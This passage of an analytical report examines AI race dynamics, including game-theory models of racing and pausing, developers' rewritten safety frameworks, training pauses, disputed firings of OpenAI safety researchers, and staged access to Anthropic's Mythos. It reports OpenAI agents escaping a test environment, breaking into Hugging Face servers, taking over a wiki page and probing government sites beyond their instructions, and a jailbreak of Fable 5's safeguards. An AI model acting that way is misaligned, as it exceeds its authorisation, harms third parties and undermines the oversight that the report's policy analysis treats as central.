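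These results depend on an unusual kind of inequality, in which hubs have more connections than other developers but not necessarily better technology. A hub earns more because its earnings add up across all its links, so its neighbours tend to copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of links, the benefit of inequality almost vanished.

The simulation also assumes that competitors imitate success. A rival might instead treat a regulated leader's caution as an opening, as the trailing state does in Stafford and colleagues' model. The simulation leaves out harm to bystanders, since only the risk-takers lose their gains in a disaster. Its results support looking for influential developers before writing rules for everyone, but it is unclear whether restraint would spread from a handful of companies at the frontier, since each is trying to overtake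 the others.

### States that share the risk but do not race

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, working on the American atomic bomb, raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy all complex life. His calculations were flawed, but as Stafford and colleagues recount, physicists were still worried when the United States tested the bomb in 1945. Fear of a German bomb had helped drive the project. People in neutral countries faced the same risk but had no say in the test.

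The same gap appears in the example of the trailing state. At a hostility of 0.5, gambling improves that state's expected result by 0.05. A neutral country that doesn't care who wins, but would suffer just as much from a disaster, expects to lose 0.1 from the gamble, and neither racer has a reason to take that loss into account.

Stafford and colleagues consider whether middle powers should help a reckless laggard catch up, so that it no longer needs to gamble, or help the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Either could work in the model. But too little help could turn a hopeless laggard into a capable one, and a government would need good intelligence to know which kind it faced. Stafford and colleagues think it may be better to reduce hostility through institutions that build trust, or to offer both rivals rewards and threaten them with penalties. A single middle power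 has little to offer or threaten, which is one reason to form coalitions.

States can also prepare for a race they cannot stop. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to focus on avoiding disaster however fast AI advances, partly by making its AI infrastructure more resilient and partly by developing defences against an adversary's military AI. A smaller state could more easily make its infrastructure resilient than develop such defences.

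States outside the main contest may add to the danger as well as suffer from it. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states serve as testing grounds for military AI. Great powers see what works, which gives them a reason to speed up their own programmes. Such wars are common, with 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

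Fighters also carry skills from one conflict to another. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and Ukrainian investigators have reportedly looked into whether people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion for drone training. The rise began before those reports, so the training cannot explain all of it. Kempkey and colleagues note that these transfers have so far involved human skill, not AI expertise.

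They think it likely that smaller wars speed up competition in military AI. Whether this makes war between great powers more likely depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attackers or defenders. Their most speculative argument is that a government at war, like a trailing state, might gamble on deploying AI it cannot fully control because waiting could mean defeat. Throughout, they assume that smaller states and armed groups will get access to highly capable AI, and they judge the direction of each effect but not its size.

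### Is racing self-defeating?

The strategic case for racing to build superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically relevant tasks) assumes that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that this same assumption makes the race self-defeating. A state that puts survival first might go to war to stop its rival from gaining that advantage. They argue that racing would also raise the risk of losing control of the AI and undermine liberal democracy. They therefore see a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer to hold back if it could trust the other to do the same.

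Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that the United States might lose the race. They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, since its public statements and behaviour don't clearly point that way. If they are right, an American rush to superintelligence could prompt China to start racing.

The best reply comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous moment and use part of its advantage to improve safety. He thought an international safety treaty "fanciful", but *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes this. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports him, because a leader with a larger margin takes more care. But in that model the leader is completely safe only if its lead is at least as large as the hostility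 between the teams and it knows how large that lead is.

Rendall and colleagues answer that Aschenbrenner's plan also requires China not to attack while it falls behind, and Washington to want to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that Washington wants this under President Trump. This makes the plan a weaker prediction of what the present government would do, though a different government might use a lead as Aschenbrenner hoped.

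In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Kreps argues that reaching AGI faster could make relations between great powers more stable, while Brundage warns that uncontrolled competition risks disaster. They disagree partly about whether a long, uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than a short one.

Rendall and colleagues want states to share ways of keeping AI under control, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Stafford and colleagues' warning about small safety advances applies to such sharing, which is most clearly beneficial when the method works well or when the rival would deploy its system anyway.

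### When self-interest favours a pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that states might stop racing out of self-interest. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, the chance of catastrophe is 15%, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. If a pausing state wins, the chance is zero. When the winner takes everything, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0 and a catastrophe costs each state C.

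The table shows how large C must be before a state pauses, when the states are fairly certain how much capability superintelligence requires. The leader in the uneven race has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| | Level race, either state | Uneven race, leader | Uneven race, trailing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses if its rival pauses | 1.6 | Any cost | 3.6 |
| Pauses even if its rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

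When neither state is ahead, both race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, each does what it expects the other to do. If winning brings a smaller advantage, with a safe loss worth 0.3 instead of 0, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

In the uneven race, the leader pauses at C = 2 but the trailing state doesn't, because the leader's pause raises the trailing state's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Both pause when C is above 3.6. A clear lead can therefore make a pause easier to reach than in a level race, because the leader will stop without needing to trust its rival first.

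Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see a catastrophe as seriously harmful. They cite opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, and the creation of government safety institutes. This evidence shows concern, but it doesn't measure how much a government would give up to avoid the risk. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2025 for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

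In the model, even if both states pause, one of them still wins, and does so safely. Pausing is therefore closer to slow, perfectly careful development than to an open-ended ban, so it looks more attractive than it might be to a government that expects a ban to delay the benefits for decades.

The strongest reply is a RAND model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), in which each of two countries chooses to develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a probability x of being first.

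Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2. If the shared cost is 2, a country gets 6 when both keep to the normal pace but 6.4 if it alone accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 4 each. If the shared cost is 4, accelerating alone yields only 4.4, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country whose rival accelerates gets 2 by accelerating as well and −0.4 by holding back.

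Increasing the harm further never changes that last comparison, just as with the shared catastrophe in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' race. When the contest is level in Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses while its rival races still wins 18% of the time, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. If a catastrophe is bad enough, that reduction alone justifies pausing. The two models differ on whether one state's pause makes the world safer.

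If restraint by one side achieves little, fear of catastrophe can give countries a reason to make an agreement, but it won't make them hold back without one. Abraham and colleagues conclude that each country needs a way to check what the other is doing. When they let the countries choose again in every period, each can keep the other restrained by threatening to accelerate if it cheats, but only if the cheating is visible. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. A third country that wants the racers to slow down may therefore do more good by helping them verify a pause than by persuading them that the danger is real.

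## What competition has done to safety testing and safety promises

In Abraham and colleagues' model, restraint lasts only if each side can see what the other is doing. AI developers have made some of their restraint visible by publishing *safety frameworks*, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they promise to do if a model has them. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and each developer can rewrite its own. Since 2025 developers have weakened some of these promises and hurried some releases, but they have also delayed models and training runs to their own disadvantage.

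### Promises that developers rewrote

Changes to the frameworks are the best-documented cases, because anyone can compare the old and new versions. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had made one of the strongest promises, to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough. The policy also covered releases. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) describes how Anthropic had to add protections if a model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make a biological weapon. If it couldn't add them at once, it had to take a temporary step, such as weakening the model or postponing its release.

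In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to halt training unilaterally. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that halting would help nobody if competitors pressed ahead. Competition was only part of the reason Anthropic gave. It also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model was dangerous, and that American politics had turned against regulation. Blaming rivals suits the company too, since it is easier than admitting that the promise had become too expensive. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it publishes regular risk reports.

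By June 2026 Anthropic was offering to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, argues that Anthropic would never have to keep this promise because some rival would always refuse. The condition looks more reasonable in the models of a release race, where a firm that waits alone loses customers and does little to protect the public.

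Under the second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met these conditions. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 has a looser provision, under which Google's adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

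Such a clause can weaken a promise even if the developer never uses it, because rivals can no longer count on the developer's restraint. It also makes the public's protection depend on the least careful company that can build a comparable model. Users and outsiders could not enforce the original promises, so they had no say when developers changed them.

Coggins and colleagues (2025) concluded from the text of OpenAI's 2025 framework that it did not guarantee any measures to reduce risk. OpenAI nevertheless cited the framework in August 2026 when it slowed work on a model called Astra. By then it was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

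### Late reports and shorter tests

Developers usually publish their safety test results in a system card or model card, a report that accompanies a new model. In 2023 Google, OpenAI and other companies promised the White House that they would publish such reports for all significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but published its model card three weeks later, saying that the first release was experimental. In the meantime, users and outside researchers had to rely on Google's word that the model was safe. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it wasn't a frontier model.

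It is easy to check when a company published a safety report, but hard to tell why it published late. The company might be racing a rival, or it might have assigned too few people to write the report. Late publication is also not universal. OpenAI published a detailed safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* examines at length.

Independent graders have been unimpressed by AI companies' safety efforts. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, and no company received more than a D for its plans to keep control of very powerful AI. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it would be expected to rate such plans poorly, but a panel of outside experts assigns the grades.

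The evidence of shortened testing is weaker because most of it comes from unnamed people. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers days to examine its newest models, down from months. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 before its release in 2023. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That may be true, but skilled people find some dangerous abilities only after a long search.

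Anthropic, by contrast, delayed a release for safety testing despite competitive pressure. In February 2025 its safety team warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then nearly ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was completing an investment round that valued Anthropic at over $61 billion. He still ordered more tests, according to Infobae's account of Bloomberg's reporting. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision to delay "painful". If a delay of about a week is that painful, a developer will find it hard to give outside testers several months.

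### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Safety researchers can be a weaker party inside a powerful company. They may know more than anyone else about a model's dangers, but their employer controls their access to the model and decides what they may tell outsiders.

Around the start of October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three of them, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, a non-profit evaluator. METR was investigating how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment in the summer and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Balesni was working with other companies to preserve *monitorability*, people's ability to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning.

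In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI's leaders said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in public. They said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it forgave mistakes made in good faith. They promised to place outside assessors inside the company.

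The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him, and only verbally, was the way he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites 'significant breach of trust'* (2026), OpenAI told Balesni that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denied it. In a published letter, reported in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

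Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not published its findings and the researchers can report only what it told them. Both accounts could be partly right, since someone can break an information policy while doing useful safety work. Most outside commentators sided with the researchers, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, but they had no better access to the facts. Wang's warning about the effect on colleagues applies whichever account is correct. Staff who don't know exactly why the three were fired can't tell which conversations with outsiders are safe, and may avoid them all.

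OpenAI had dismissed researchers over alleged leaks before. In 2024 it reportedly fired Pavel Izmailov and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later argued for an American lead in AI (Silicon, *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*). Two similar episodes do not establish a pattern of retaliation, because any company with valuable secrets will sometimes fire people for leaking them.

In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms could greatly reduce the chance of releasing an unsafe product by sharing test results. But real results may also contain trade secrets, so competition indirectly gives companies a reason to restrict what their safety staff share.

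Competition also gives these employees some leverage, because they can leave for a rival. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led its alignment work (making models act as people intend), left for Anthropic in 2024 and joined a third company six months later. But researchers who leave lose access to their former employer's models, and the public loses people inside the company who could have noticed a problem.

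Employees have more influence when they act together. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development. They wrote that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Wang, who signed, guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier companies. They can observe this pressure closely, although people who worry about it were more likely to sign.

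### When developers slowed down anyway

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in the second half of 2026, without waiting for all their rivals to agree.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Fortune (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*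 attributes the pause to the break-in at Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra. Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning as rapid AI progress raises safety, alignment*).

OpenAI paused training while it was under commercial pressure. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that its revenue had grown by 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion. Some investors were disappointed because Anthropic was growing much faster. In Stafford and colleagues' model of rival states, a competitor that is falling behind may gamble, but OpenAI became more careful, at least with this training. Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later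 ones. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had paused for safety or because a training run had gone badly, and Liu reports that online commentators suspected safety could become a convenient excuse for a bad run.

In September more evidence emerged of misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents, including their takeover of a German wiki page, which Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI had failed to disclose. Later that month the company admitted that agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. Hours later it announced a second pause in training its latest models, to last until it was confident in "additional safeguards", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

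OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" because of the risk of unauthorised behaviour, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). On 17 November, seven weeks after announcing the delay, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It rated the new model critical for cybersecurity and added what it called its strongest safeguards yet. A critical rating therefore no longer keeps a model from customers if OpenAI judges its safeguards good enough. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow its releases.

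Anthropic's main delay is to *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of building a model. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, and it will wait longer if this work is not good enough by January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving over 100 more. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into more capable ones.

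Amodei argues that a six-week delay is substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. The estimate measures only the time gained, not the benefit of having better security in place when training begins.

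The 14-day wait could matter more. Lifland expects that if developers kept to it throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026). They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result isn't independent support for Lifland's. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

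Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original starting date or the new one, and that the company kept launching products while it delayed training. But it also notes that in October, before listing its shares, Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors. A false disclosure could have brought legal trouble, which makes it more likely that Anthropic did postpone something. Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

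Amodei thinks competition can raise standards as well as lower them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then became much more interested in those practices. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and in October OpenAI said it was completing contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic, but it was also under pressure from the Hugging Face incident and from the researchers it had dismissed.

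Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to set an example, which pushes its rivals to go faster too. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. His strategy helps outsiders only if the better practices reduce the danger by more than the extra speed increases it, and nobody has measured either effect.

### What 272 experts expect

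In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, except when naming their overall concerns.

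One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial loss.

Competitive dynamics had a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with the two other highest-rated risks, dangerous capabilities and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. Experts put the chance of catastrophe from competition at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) if companies and governments added no further safeguards, and at 7% with practical, cost-effective ones. This was one of the largest falls for any risk, perhaps because experts consider racing easier to restrain than most other dangers, and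 perhaps also because the estimate started high.

The experts judged AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as the public and employees subject to AI decisions, highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of the risks. They judged developers moderately to highly vulnerable, and suppliers of computing power and data only minimally vulnerable to most risks. They gave most of the responsibility for preventing harm to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose models. Saeri and colleagues warn that competition could weaken both governments and developers at once, because developers who are careful fall behind their competitors, and developers have a reason to lobby for weaker rules.

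These figures are opinions about the future, and they may be too high. Specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Only 20% of the 826 people invited through trackable channels completed the survey, and those most worried about AI may have been the most eager to answer. Europeans and North Americans made up 79% of the panel, so the ratings reflect few views from countries with little say over AI. The panel answered before the pauses of 2026.

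### Was competition the cause?

A company without rivals might also test too little, as the single firm in Choi and colleagues' model does when its liability is weak. A short test or a late report therefore does not by itself show that a developer was racing rivals.

Safety work is expensive whether or not a developer has rivals. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it monitors. In September 2026, OpenAI was so short of capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Competition makes such costs harder to accept, because customers who can't get a service from one developer may go to another.

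New evidence best explains the greater caution of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei says he changed his mind because of the Hugging Face incident and because progress sped up as AI helped to build its successors. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. OpenAI gave similar reasons for its pauses. But new evidence of danger cannot explain why a developer would shorten its tests in 2025, when its models were becoming more capable.

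AI developers faced political pressure both for and against caution. In October 2025 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused an Anthropic co-founder of fear-mongering to win favourable regulation (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Anthropic blamed the political climate when it dropped its promise four months later. By September 2026 lawmakers were pressing developers to slow down, and OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives met President Trump. Trump himself refused to slow AI development because he wanted to preserve the American lead over China.

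The evidence that competition is to blame is strongest where developers themselves cited their rivals, as OpenAI did in its 2025 framework and Anthropic did when it abandoned its promise to stop. It is weakest for the dismissals, because even the reason for them is disputed.

The pauses are harder to explain as part of a simple race, in which no firm would wait alone. But most of them affected future models while the companies went on selling current ones, and they were short enough for a leading developer to keep its place. Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 may be an exception. Tech Trenches reports Amodei as saying that this probably used up "a significant chunk" of the company's lead of several months. If so, Anthropic was willing to give up some of its advantage, though the size of the loss is again its own estimate.

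## Who gets access to the most capable models

Anthropic let a small number of organisations use Mythos while withholding it from the public. This is *staged access*, in which a developer releases a model first to selected organisations and only later, or never, to everyone else. Choi and colleagues' model of a release race does not include this option. Staged access can protect people outside the selected group, because most attackers are outside it too, but it also makes those people dependent on whoever selects the group. In April 2026 Anthropic made the selection, and by the end of June the US government also had a say.

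### Who got into Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026. The model is so good with code that it had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software, but the same ability can help an attacker break in. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was concerned the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely that year. The company therefore limited access to members of a programme called Project Glasswing, who were to find and fix flaws in their own software before anyone exploited them.

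Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists twelve launch partners, all with headquarters in the United States: Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, and $4 million in donations to groups that work on the security of open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain.

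Companies elsewhere soon wanted access too. In mid-April Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe said that British financial institutions would get the model within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Indian payment companies had no such promise. The next day, Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that One97 Communications, Razorpay and Pine Labs were pressing Anthropic to let them use the model to check their own systems.

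On 2 June Anthropic added 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes all 150 as new and puts the first group at roughly 50 members, which is consistent with the eleven outside launch partners and over 40 others. The total is therefore about 200, the figure in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives 100 New Organizations Access to Mythos* incorrectly treats 150 as the total, and so counts only 100 organisations as new.

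Anthropic did not name the new members. A source told the Financial Times that they came from countries friendly to the United States. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats the newspaper's list, which names Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, India and eight European countries. The list is incomplete, but it includes no country in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia, and India is the only listed country that isn't rich.

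Anthropic chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Starting with widely used software makes sense because one repair protects everyone who installs it. Glasswing members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and a clinic outside the programme is safer if the maker of its operating system was a member. But a tax office in a country of five million people, running software written only for it, would be unlikely to qualify and would gain nothing from repairs to programs it doesn't use.

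### Should the list have been longer?

Anthropic argued for limiting Mythos to a short list of users because nobody yet knew how to release such a model safely. In June it wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of Mythos-level abilities. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and argued that restricting Mythos would give defenders a head start. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, agreed in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* that the industry needed time to prepare.

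The head start was short. By late June, OpenAI was reporting that its new GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit software flaws, while writing only about a third as much text. This is only one benchmark, and OpenAI ran it, but the result suggests that defenders waiting for a later round of Glasswing had less time than they might have expected.

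The programme was too small to meet the need that Anthropic itself described. The company wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos, or at most one for every thousand likely to need them.

Underfunded organisations were especially unlikely to get in. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which is sensible, because someone who broke into a member's systems might be able to use the model. But small hospitals with old computers and no security staff would probably fail to meet those requirements, and they are among the organisations that most need help.

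The price of the model is a smaller obstacle. Anthropic charged members $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) that Mythos Preview read and $125 for every million it wrote. Scanning a large program might involve reading 100 million tokens and writing 10 million, which would cost $3,750. Many hospitals could afford that, but they would find it much harder to pay people to check the results and install the fixes. Anthropic says this work now limits progress in cybersecurity.

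Admitting every small hospital would therefore do less good than it seems, since many would receive a list of flaws they could not fix. They would gain more if their software suppliers had access and sent them tested repairs. Even then, attackers can learn from a repair where the flaw was, so organisations that install it late may temporarily be in more danger than before. Anthropic offers organisations outside Glasswing a product called Claude Security, which uses its public models to scan code and suggest repairs. It was also discussing how to help open-source projects review and fix flaws. But it committed only $4 million in donations, compared with the $100 million in credits, though credits cost Anthropic less than their face value.

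Staged access also affects competition between companies. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security services, could use Mythos Preview from the first day. A small security firm outside the programme had to compete with them using a weaker public model. Anthropic may have picked the large firms because they protect the most customers, but the choice gave them an advantage over their smaller competitors.

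### Nineteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. The directive required it to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and says a US official confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department.

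CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality. Its other models kept working.

| Date | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
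| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public, worldwide | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | US government bars foreign nationals | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | US government approves a partial return | No customers | Over 100 US companies and agencies |
| 30 June | US government lifts the controls | No customers yet | The same US organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic begins restoring public access | The public, worldwide | US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

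The figure of over 100 organisations comes from Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all of them were American. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, reports that the company was still negotiating with the government over foreign Glasswing partners and some American ones.

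Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached conditions to the return. In a letter that Reuters saw, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. His department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

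### Was the order justified?

The US government feared that hostile users could *jailbreak* the models, which means getting round their safeguards. It was particularly worried about military and intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere. CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons.

The government acted after learning of a report from Amazon, an Anthropic supplier and Glasswing partner. Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

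Anthropic replied that the report described minor flaws and routine defensive work. It then tested other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same flaws. Every model tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that recalling a model over such a narrow bypass would stop almost all new releases if the government treated every developer the same way.

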